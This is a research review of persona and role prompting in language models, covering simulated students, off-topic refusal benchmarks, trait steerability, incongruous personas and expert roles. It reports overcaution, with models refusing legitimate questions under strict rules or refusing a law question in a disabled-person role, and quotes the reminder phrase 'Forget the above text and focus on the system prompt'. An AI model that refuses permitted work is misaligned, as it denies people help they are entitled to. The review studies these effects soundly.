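Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but more capable models still have the problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6, who had answered questions about short texts. They prompted each model to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old and warned it that the student "may not always answer correctly".

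| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Real pupils | 68.7% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% |

The models' scores were also bunched near the top. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, random guessing came closer to the real pupils' scores than any of the models did.

The prompt may have contributed to this. If about 69% of children answer a question correctly, the right answer is the typical one, so a model that gives the typical answer to each question will score close to 100%, though a typical child would not. The warning about errors leaves out which questions to get wrong and how many.

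Balog and Bakken also instructed two models to act as a below-average student. One mostly did not follow the instruction. The other did, but a method that restricts what the model can see matched the pupils' scores more closely. In that method, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts, then the software removes the text and the model has to answer from its notes. With this method, the gap between simulated and real average scores fell from 29 percentage points to 13 for GPT-5.4, and from 30 to 9 for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

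Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose them, so most of the improvement came from the missing information. The simulated pupils still struggled with different questions from the real ones. Question difficulty for GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.22 with difficulty for the children, compared with 0.90 between two groups of children. Removing information makes the model ignorant, but a child can also misunderstand information that is on the page.

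Education researchers call this mismatch the competence paradox. As *StudentSim* (2026) summarises it, a broadly capable model produces fluent but unreliable student text because its usual reasoning and helpfulness override the description of the student. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating exactly what the student does and doesn't know, so that each mistake follows from a stated gap. That would remove the vagueness from the description, provided the model follows it.

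A role instruction often fails to override the model's default behavior. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave seven models specific misconceptions about a subject and then offered them different kinds of feedback. A believable student should give up a misconception only when the feedback addresses it. GPT-OSS-120B abandoned its misconception at least 92% of the time with every kind of feedback.

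The most capable models are often bad at making realistic mistakes, but realism doesn't always decline as capability increases. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), errors by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were among the closest to those in real student code, while errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less similar.

### Writing like a child

Sounding like a child and knowing as little as one are separate tasks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) prints a reply from a detailed simulation of a child aged six to eight that begins "i dont know if i shud help my mommy says not to touch things". The spelling and the run-on sentence are convincing. This is a selected sample, but it shows that a model can write very differently from the default assistant's polished style.

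Dong and colleagues measured style by having models write essays as people of different ages. They used the Flesch–Kincaid readability formula to estimate the US school grade needed to read each essay. The formula doesn't measure the knowledge an essay shows, so "Iron melts at 1,538 degrees" could pass as a child's sentence.

They also tried shorter and more detailed versions of each role, which makes it possible to compare the effect of detail with that of amplification. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-14B:

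| Role | Target grade | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 6, short prompt | 2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Age 6, detailed prompt | 2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Age 12, short prompt | 7 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Age 12, detailed prompt | 6 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Age 18, short prompt | 12 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Age 18, detailed prompt | 12 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

For the 12-year-old, a more detailed prompt lowered the reading level by more than four grades, nearly as much as amplifying the short prompt did, so much of the original error came from the short prompt's vagueness. For the six-year-old, neither detail nor amplification came close to the target, and combining them still left the text more than four grades too hard. Llama-3.1-8B did much better with the detailed prompt alone, reaching grade 3.9.

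The problem was different for the 18-year-old, where amplifying the detailed prompt overshot the target and took the essay from more than two grades too hard to almost three grades too easy. The formula pushes the text further from the default assistant's style but has no way to stop at the target. Dong and colleagues report that amplification cuts the average error by nearly half, but this holds only for Qwen-2.5-14B. For the other four models, the reduction at α = 2 was between 10% and 25%.

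### Refusing to help

Many companies want a chatbot that answers only questions about their own business, which requires it to turn down harmless requests about anything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this with 21 chatbot roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each role has a detailed system prompt that describes the role, lists what the chatbot may and may not do, supplies a reply for off-topic requests, and gives examples of good answers and refusals.

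The legitimate questions fit the role. The off-topic ones come from the general knowledge test MMLU, in fields such as maths. Lei and colleagues also had a Llama model rewrite the off-topic questions so that they looked relevant to the chatbot's job while still asking for the same information. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for legitimate questions and the average refusal rate for the two off-topic sets. These are the English results:

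| Model | Legitimate, accepted | Off-topic, refused | Disguised, refused | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B answered three quarters of the openly off-topic questions despite explicit rules and examples, so vague instructions are unlikely to be the cause. But the two best models, Claude and Gemini models from 2025, almost always kept to their role. They have been through extensive post-training too, so post-training evidently doesn't always make a model resist this kind of role. Refusing off-topic questions may even have become part of the default assistant's behaviour, because companies commonly ask for it.

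Lei and colleagues found that it also helped to add a reminder after the user's question, beginning "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". With it, Llama-3.3-70B refused 85% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98% of the legitimate ones. This suggests that the model had the relevant rules in its context but gave too much weight to the latest message. The same reminder made Gemma-3-27B much too strict, and its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 74% to 37%.

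Dong and colleagues used a smaller sample from this benchmark to test amplification. In each cell, the three percentages are for α = 0, 1 and 2:

| Model | Legitimate, accepted | Off-topic, refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3, 36.5, 25.1 | 65.5, 76.2, 86.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8, 83.8, 75.0 | 33.1, 46.5, 59.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4, 79.9, 73.1 | 51.9, 61.3, 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9, 72.5, 43.9 | 17.9, 60.6, 80.7 |
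| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3, 66.0, 61.0 | 50.3, 75.5, 77.2 |

Acceptance falls most steeply for Llama-3.1-8B, the example given earlier, but the other four models show the same pattern. A prompt full of rules about refusing probably makes a model slightly more likely to refuse every question, and the formula multiplies that effect along with the useful one.

Dong and colleagues found a better version by replacing the default prompt with one for an "overly helpful assistant" that answers everything regardless of its role. Llama-3.1-8B then accepted 97% of legitimate questions at α = 2 and refused 55% of off-topic ones. But it refused only 3.5% of disguised questions, and the other four models refused fewer of these than they did with no amplification. These results contradict the paper's claim that this version is particularly good with disguised questions. None of these experiments included the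 reminder, which would have been a strong baseline and easy to add.

### One statement or five

Traits and opinions don't usually require a model to be less capable, so they can be used to test whether models also resist roles that don't affect their competence. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured this for 32 dimensions, including agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the end justifies the means. The system prompt told the model that it abides by certain principles, listed as one or more statements such as "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness". The model was then asked whether it would make other statements about the same trait, and answered yes or no.

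Most models don't start from neutral. Phi-3-mini, for example, was already close to the maximum for openness, so a prompt could hardly make it more open. Miehling and colleagues therefore compare each result with the model's starting point. For steering in the positive direction with k statements, their steerability index is

γ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the distribution of the model's answers without steering, and p_k is the distribution with k statements. The extremes p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions for a model that always answers in the positive or negative direction, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become another.

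Suppose a model starts with an agreeableness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a prompt for agreeableness raises this to 0.9, the index is about 0.1. If the opposite prompt lowers it to 0.3, the index in that direction is about 0.5. The sum, 0.6, is the share of the scale that the two prompts cover.

With one statement, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. One would expect this from a model that starts near the positive end and has little room to move further that way. Granite-7B, a small IBM model, barely moved in either direction.

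A single statement was sometimes enough to displace the default assistant. When asked about starting arguments without a role, Llama-3-8B said that it was a digital assistant with no personal interactions. It replied that it loved to "stir the pot" after being given only the statement about ignoring other people's needs.

Dong and colleagues repeated the benchmark with one statement and with five. The table gives the sum of the two indices:

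| Model | One statement | One statement, α = 2 | Five statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On every model, adding four sentences to the prompt helped more than strongly amplifying the first one. For traits and opinions, much of the apparent resistance to the role therefore comes from a lack of detail. The benefit of amplification is also uncertain, because in a separate breakdown in the same paper, it raises Qwen-2.5-7B only from 0.77 to 0.82 when the prompt contains one statement.

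The benchmark is fairly easy, since the model only has to recognise that two statements belong to the same trait. A model could do this perfectly and still answer open questions as the default assistant would. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no answers may be a poor guide to longer ones.

### Models with different training

Comparing models before and after post-training tests more directly whether it causes the resistance. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) did this for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, measuring how well each predicted the desired text when the context indicated what kind of text to produce. On tasks with free-text answers, the post-trained version did worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in two. This supports Dong and colleagues' explanation, but the tasks cover much more than role-play, so it doesn't prove that the explanation holds for the six-year-old case.

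*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained a model on what users write in conversations with chatbots. This model simulated users better than assistant models that had only been prompted to act like users. Its advantage could come from the many real examples it learned from as well as from its lack of an assistant's habits.

The competition between the two roles is also visible in a model's activations, where Lu and colleagues found a direction for the default assistant. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction for the user. They had Qwen-3.5-9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations from the two. The resulting vector pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested,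 including cooperativeness and rationality, although the cosine similarities were modest.

Adding the vector made the model write more like a user. A judge rated how brief and informal the model's requests were, and how gradually they gave information, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Jeong and colleagues steered at the best layer, the average rating rose from 1.5 to 3.8, which was higher than when they prompted the model to write a user-like message. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the average to 1.05.

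The vector was less successful at reproducing when users give up. Jeong and colleagues showed the model real conversations in which the user left after the eighth turn, and asked it after each turn whether the user would continue. At the highest steering strength, the model predicted that the user would leave in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. But it named the correct turn only 4.4% of the time, the same as without steering, and often had the user leaving after the first turn.

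In simulated maths tutoring, the steered model's writing style became more like that of real students. It also exaggerated the behaviour its prompt described, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students, and sometimes overrode the differences between individual student profiles.

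## Personas whose traits rarely occur together

A role can also fail because its traits rarely occur together. For example, a persona might be politically liberal and want the United States to spend more on its military. Most liberals don't want this, but the two traits are compatible, whereas being both an alien and a human is arguably a contradiction. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people. In a congruous persona, such as a liberal who wants a smaller military, the traits make each other more likely.

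Real people often hold such combinations of views. In a Pew Research Center survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. A model that can play only consistent partisans would misrepresent almost half of these people.

### Building and scoring the personas

Liu and colleagues built each persona from a demographic label and a stance. The labels came in three pairs: liberal and conservative, white and Black, male and female. For each pair, they used Pew surveys to choose 20 stances on which the two groups differed strongly. They left out any stance held by fewer than 5% of either group, so none of the personas is extremely rare. They attached each stance to both labels in the pair, which gave a congruous and an incongruous version, and also tested the stance with no label.

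Seven models each wrote 50 statements for each prompt. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, and four versions of Tulu 2, which is also based on Llama 2. Each statement had to be something that the persona would agree with but other people would not. GPT-4 then judged whether each of the 105,000 statements was more likely to support the stance in the prompt or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage of statements judged to support the stance in the prompt. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4's judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

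| Topic | Stance only | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The gap between congruous and incongruous personas averaged 9.7 points. GPT-4 was choosing between two sides, so a model that ignored the stance would score around 50, which makes the drop to 75.9 in politics more serious than it may look. The gap tended to be larger for stances that divided the two groups more.

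When the models failed, they often wrote the opinion people associate with the label, even though the prompt asked for the opposite. Some failures may be less clear-cut. For example, a liberal who wants a larger military could truthfully say that the government should do more for the poor, and GPT-4 might count this as support for military cuts.

### Why a label can outweigh a stated opinion

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the label. Most liberals hold certain opinions, so the word "liberal" makes all of those opinions more likely in the output, including the one that the prompt rules out. On political stances, models given only the stance took the assigned side 91.6% of the time, or odds of about 11 to 1. Adding the incongruous label cut the odds to about 3 to 1. Adding the congruous label barely changed them, at about 12 to 1, probably because it added little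 information beyond the stance.

The models might instead be bad at following instructions. The next table gives each model's political scores, along with a measure of how varied its statements were:

| Model | Post-training | Congruous | Incongruous | Semantic diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | human ratings | 100.0 | 83.5 | 0.186 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | human ratings | 94.1 | 78.5 | 0.415 |
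| Llama-2-Chat 7B | human ratings | 93.4 | 78.7 | 0.353 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | preference pairs | 90.6 | 81.5 | 0.478 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | preference pairs | 93.5 | 69.5 | 0.431 |
| Tulu 2 70B | examples only | 86.3 | 75.6 | 0.535 |
| Tulu 2 7B | examples only | 90.0 | 63.8 | 0.522 |

GPT-3.5 took the right side every time when the prompt contained only the stance, and congruous personas have two parts just as incongruous ones do. Neither the stance instruction by itself nor the number of parts therefore explains the difficulty. A model's general ability seems to matter. The small Tulu models lost 24 to 26 points on incongruous personas and the large ones lost 9 to 11, although size made no such difference for Llama-2-Chat.

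Post-training with a reward model isn't necessary for the stereotyping, because the two Tulu models trained only on example answers also have gaps, of 11 and 26 points. A general preference for liberal opinions wouldn't explain the gaps, because the same stances appear in both columns. Liu and colleagues did find such a preference, however. Models trained on human ratings were easier to steer overall, and the improvement was greatest for stances associated with liberals and women.

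Reward models could still make the problem worse. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whether seven open reward models scored stereotyped sentences above sentences that contradict the stereotype. On one benchmark, two of them scored the stereotyped sentences higher, while several others showed no clear difference. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly changed the opinions reflected in its scores. Elle didn't test incongruous personas, so the size of any effect on them is unknown.

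### Steerable but repetitive

GPT-3.5, the most steerable model, also gave the narrowest range of views. Liu and colleagues measured semantic diversity by converting a model's statements for one persona into vectors and averaging the cosine distance between them. GPT-3.5 scored 0.186, about a third as high as the Tulu models trained only on examples. If a simulated liberal always gives the same argument for a larger military, the model has followed its instruction but poorly represents the liberals who hold that view.

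A model's own survey answers barely predicted which stances it could argue for. Liu and colleagues gave the models the original Pew questions without a persona and noted which side they chose. The models were easier to steer towards that side in 51.5% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Dual-stream refinement

All seven models date from 2023. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues studied the same problem in three newer but still small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

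They define incongruity by a person's answers. Let p(r | B, q) be the share of people with backstory B who give answer r to question q. A person's real answer is incongruous if this share is low. Their example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because of concerns about power grid stability.

In their data, however, they count a persona as incongruous when the person's answer differs from the group's most common one. This standard is much looser than Liu and colleagues', and 61% of the data meets it. If a group splits 40%, 35% and 25% between three answers, most of its members count as incongruous, even though all three answers are common.

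The QuirkyMind method gives the model each persona in two streams. The first is the ordinary text of the backstory and question. For the second, a separate network compresses that text into a single vector, and a small adapter turns the vector into 32 "soft tokens", which enter the model's context as words do but don't correspond to real words. The text is meant to preserve the details, while the compressed version is meant to keep the identity stable.

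The refinement stage goes through a person's survey answers as if they were turns in a conversation, alternating between two training steps. The first compares the model's internal state with a vector for each possible answer. If s(r) is the cosine similarity for answer r, divided by a constant, training reduces the loss

L = −log [ exp(s(true answer)) / Σ_r exp(s(r)) ]

If the true answer scores 2 and two other answers score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the true answer's score or lowering the others reduces the loss. The second step trains the adapter to make the model more likely to write the true answer in words. Finally, a LoRA add-on learns the format of the task. The model's original weights stay fixed throughout.

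Chu and colleagues tested whether the models could predict the answers of Pew respondents who weren't in the training data. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over seven topics:

| Method and persona | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt, congruous | 28.6 | 29.3 | 28.5 |
| Plain prompt, incongruous | 28.4 | 27.8 | 26.8 |
| QuirkyMind, congruous | 35.4 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
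| QuirkyMind, incongruous | 33.9 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

QuirkyMind improves every score by 5 to 12 points. But it helps congruous personas slightly more than incongruous ones, so the gap between them grows on all three models. This is hard to reconcile with Chu and colleagues' claim that the method specifically resolves incongruity.

The plain prompt did badly with both kinds of persona. Many of the questions have four options, so its scores are close to chance. All three models also scored exactly 13.8% on politics, which suggests that they chose the same option for every persona.

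The printed sample prompt describes a conservative with an income of $50,000 to $60,000 and includes a question about whether there are too few women in top business positions. It doesn't state the person's atypical opinion, so the model has to guess it. More surprisingly, Liu and colleagues' models failed even when the prompt stated the opinion.

QuirkyMind also uses several of the person's earlier answers. The baseline prompt included only one earlier question and answer, and the three models averaged 30.2%, 34.5% and 29.3% with it, so some of the improvement may come from the additional information. A plain prompt with all the earlier answers would have been a better baseline.

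The results for Llama are also inconsistent. The main table gives QuirkyMind 48.4% on politics, but the breakdown gives 17.9% for congruous personas and 12.3% for incongruous ones, which can't average to 48.4%. Llama's overall improvement is about 12 points if the main table is right and about 6 if the breakdown is. In the main results, nearly all of the improvement comes from the first training step. Llama's average falls from 40.7% to 27.2% without that step, but only to 38.4% without the second.

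QuirkyMind didn't clearly improve the models' free-text answers. Word overlap with reference answers fell slightly for Llama and Mistral and rose for Qwen, and all three models' answers became more repetitive. On PersonaChat, a dataset of mostly ordinary personas, QuirkyMind produced more varied text than LoRA alone (0.522 against 0.280 on a measure of distinct word pairs), but it also exaggerated the personas more (0.862 against 0.725).

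### Caricature

The exaggeration score comes from CoMPosT, a framework for detecting caricature that Cheng, Piccardi and Yang published in 2023. According to *Shachi* (2025), CoMPosT measures individuation, which is whether a persona's answers can be distinguished from a default persona's, and exaggeration, which is how much the answers amplify features linked to the persona and topic. Both measures are needed because a distinctive answer isn't always a caricature.

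Cheng and colleagues recommended giving personas more facets to make caricature less likely. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this, since exaggeration averaged 0.146 for congruous personas and 0.114 for incongruous ones. However, these averages exclude the cases where the model reverted to the stereotype, because they cover only statements that took the requested stance.

Adding traits to a persona doesn't help if a dominant label remains. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from real Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey. The full personas included a party, a past vote, and lists of people and groups that the person loved or hated. When the models rated both parties from 0 to 100, the gap between the ratings of a persona's own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among the real respondents.

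Removing the love and hate lists brought this gap down to the real value. But the personas still attributed nearly every good trait to their own party and nearly every bad one to the other. This pattern weakened only when the researchers also removed the line stating the person's party. The party label was evidently enough to produce the hostility, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation. Adding "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half didn't reduce the political division.

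Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the prompt overemphasizes opinions. A survey records somebody's position on an issue but often not how much they care about it, and the prompt then turns each answer into a standing instruction. Their main results are for GPT-4o mini, but they report the same pattern in other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

Labels don't always dominate a model's answers, however. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them judge 131 moral dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the answers. Perhaps the dilemmas had little to do with party politics, or the label had less influence among so many other attributes.

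The same study found exaggeration again on a personality questionnaire. In every model that followed its assigned traits closely, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Psychologists consider a difference of two standard deviations huge. Real people don't have assigned trait levels, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models left out most of the people between these extremes.

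Findings conflict on whether longer descriptions help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that more complex personas became less distinct from one another. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), however, more detailed and realistic profiles produced personality scores closer to those of real populations. The source of the detail may matter, because *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive in tone as a model wrote more of the description. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), conveying a person's group through a name or an interview rather than a label reduced stereotyped self-descriptions in every model tested.

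### Writing the exceptions into the prompt

The best evidence on current models comes from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, and compared the simulated opinions with the real ones. In this table, 1 means the same as among real people:

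| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of opinions within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three, produced the most rigid partisans. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other models predicted each answer separately, and this may have made its answers more uniform. The prompts didn't state any atypical opinions, so the results measure how much the models infer from a label when nothing contradicts it.

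Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, adding life stories, and telling the models that real people often hold mixed views. These changes weakened the link between unrelated opinions mainly by making the answers more random. On Qwen, a persona asked the same question twice was only 33% to 59% as consistent as a real person.

The researchers' own method gives each persona specific exceptions to the views of most people who share its politics, such as a somewhat more conservative position on climate policy. They assign these exceptions at random, more often to personas with little interest in politics, and also give each persona a set of personal values. They then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match real survey results for each party.

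On Qwen, this method reduced the correlation between unrelated opinions to 1.10 times the human level, with consistency at 95% of the human level. At equal consistency, it matched the real pattern of opinions better than every alternative in all six tests on Qwen and Gemma. The improvement on GPT-6.1-Sol was partial.

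## What a role changes besides the attribute asked for

People often write "You are an expert economist" because they want a more accurate answer, but the sentence only describes whose answer the model should give. An economist's answer could be more accurate than the default assistant's, or it could just be longer and harder to read.

### Expert roles and factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The roles were 112 occupations, such as lawyer, and 50 personal relationships, such as mother or boss. The paper's revised version covers nine open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024.

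None of the roles did significantly better than no role, and some did worse. A role from the question's own field beat other roles by only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers told The Markup (2024) that they had expected engineer roles to do better on engineering questions, but in the first version of the study they didn't.

Zheng and colleagues then picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, and accuracy rose significantly. Much of that gain could be luck, because they had 162 roles to choose from. If each role had an independent 1% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one role would succeed on 80% of the questions that the model normally gets wrong. When they tried to choose the role in advance, most of their methods did little better than choosing at random.

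### What should a role do to accuracy?

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a role should affect a model before measuring its actual effects. An expert role shouldn't make the model worse at the expert's subject. Irrelevant details, such as a name, should make no difference, while relevant attributes, such as education, should change accuracy in the expected direction.

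These rules help separate errors from reasonable interpretations of a role. It is reasonable for a model to answer fewer questions correctly after being told that it is uneducated, but getting worse at algebra after being told "Your name is Yumi" is an error, because the name is irrelevant to algebra.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge. Telling a model it was an expert improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when given roles such as "expert in ancient history", which another model wrote to suit each question. With narrower roles, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

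Averaged over all the models, these question-specific roles gave significant gains, while a broad role such as "expert in history" did not. However, the model that wrote the specific roles had been given the questions. A role such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" indicates which mathematics the question requires, so some of the gain may come from that hint.

Irrelevant details did more damage. Across twelve names and six favourite colours, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This measure uses the worst name or colour for each task, which exaggerates ordinary variation. But a regression across all the names and colours also showed a significant drop, and larger models weren't more robust. Stating in the prompt that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect answer quality helped only the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

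### A loss that depends on the scoring

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report a clearer drawback in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. In their main test, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They argue that a role strengthens what a model learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining.

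The way they scored MMLU makes this hard to generalise. The models didn't write answers. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable one as the answer. These are some of the results for matching roles:

| Model | MMLU, no added role | MMLU, with role | Written answers, no added role | Written answers, with role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
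| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |

Most of Llama's fall comes from an odd result in the social sciences, where its score dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The role for these questions was a "helpful assistant" rather than an expert. The same role lowered Llama's score on the miscellaneous questions only from 74.2% to 68.0%. It seems unlikely that a request to be helpful would erase a model's knowledge of social science but leave the rest mostly intact. The role probably interfered with how the model chose an answer letter, which may not matter to a user who gets a written answer.

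A judge model rated the written answers from 1 to 10, and these ratings give the theory mixed support. Hu and colleagues expected roles to help with writing and role-play, but roles lowered Mistral-7B's scores in all eight categories. On Qwen2.5-7B, science answers improved from 7.95 to 8.55 while coding fell from 7.40 to 6.75. Each category had only ten questions, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

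The effect on refusals was larger. A detailed "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaking prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. Such a role is meant to increase these refusals, so the increase isn't a side effect unless the model also starts to refuse harmless requests, as Dong and colleagues' chatbots did.

Hu and colleagues also tried to keep the benefits of role prompts without the drawbacks. They trained a LoRA add-on to imitate a model's better role-prompted answers, along with a switch that turns it on only for questions where it is likely to help. Qwen2.5-7B kept its MMLU score, and the score for its written answers rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

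### More depth, less clarity

A single overall score can hide what an expert role does to an answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six separate qualities, without being told which prompt had produced them. The table shows four of these and the overall average:

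| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert in the field | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Specialist chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The overall averages are almost identical because the specialist's extra depth roughly cancels the loss of clarity. Accuracy hardly changes.

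A role can add depth without adding accuracy because it gives the model no new facts. If the model learned something false about a drug in training, calling it a cardiologist won't correct the error. The role makes the model more likely to write as specialists do, with more caveats, technical terms and recommendations. Xiao and colleagues found that the specialist roles made answers substantially longer, and a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

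Whether the role helped depended on the kind of question. For advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the chosen specialist scored 4.40 overall and the model with no role scored 4.38. For explanations, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the specialist scored 4.32 and the model with no role scored 4.44. The specialist did best in medicine and psychology, and the model with no role did best in the other four fields. All these differences are small, so the separate gains in depth and safety are stronger reasons to use an expert role for advice.

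It is reasonable for a model to write less clearly when given these specialist roles, because Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage professional terminology. The general expert role reduced clarity about half as much. A developer who wants a specialist's depth in plain language could ask for both, but the study didn't test such a prompt. The judge may also rate jargon as depth, and its accuracy ratings are less reliable than checking responses against known answers.

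### Irrelevant identities

Demographic roles are a harder case because they can bring stereotypes about ability into the answer. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities, covering race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and asked them questions from 24 datasets in subjects such as maths, law, medicine and programming. One of the instructions told the model to answer with the knowledge and abilities of a person with the given identity.

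When asked directly, the 2023 model ChatGPT-3.5 answered that physical disability does not affect mathematical ability. But when given the role of a physically disabled person, its accuracy was 33% lower on average than in the role of an able-bodied person. (Drops here are relative, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as 33%.) The difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The role of a religious person reduced accuracy in college chemistry by 69%.

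Refusals accounted for 58% of the errors when the model was given the role of a disabled person. In one, the model declined a law question because it was supposedly physically unable to do legal research. Refusals are easy to notice, but the model also made more mistakes in answers that looked normal. Gupta and colleagues compared the roles of an Obama supporter and a Trump supporter on questions that the model had answered in both, and accuracy in college maths was still 39% lower in the Trump supporter role.

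Being religious implies nothing about how much chemistry somebody knows, so the instruction to match the persona's abilities doesn't justify a lower score. A lower score would make sense for "an average human", another role in the study. The prompt didn't specify the persona's education, and the model filled it in with a stereotype, much as Liu and colleagues' models did with political opinions.

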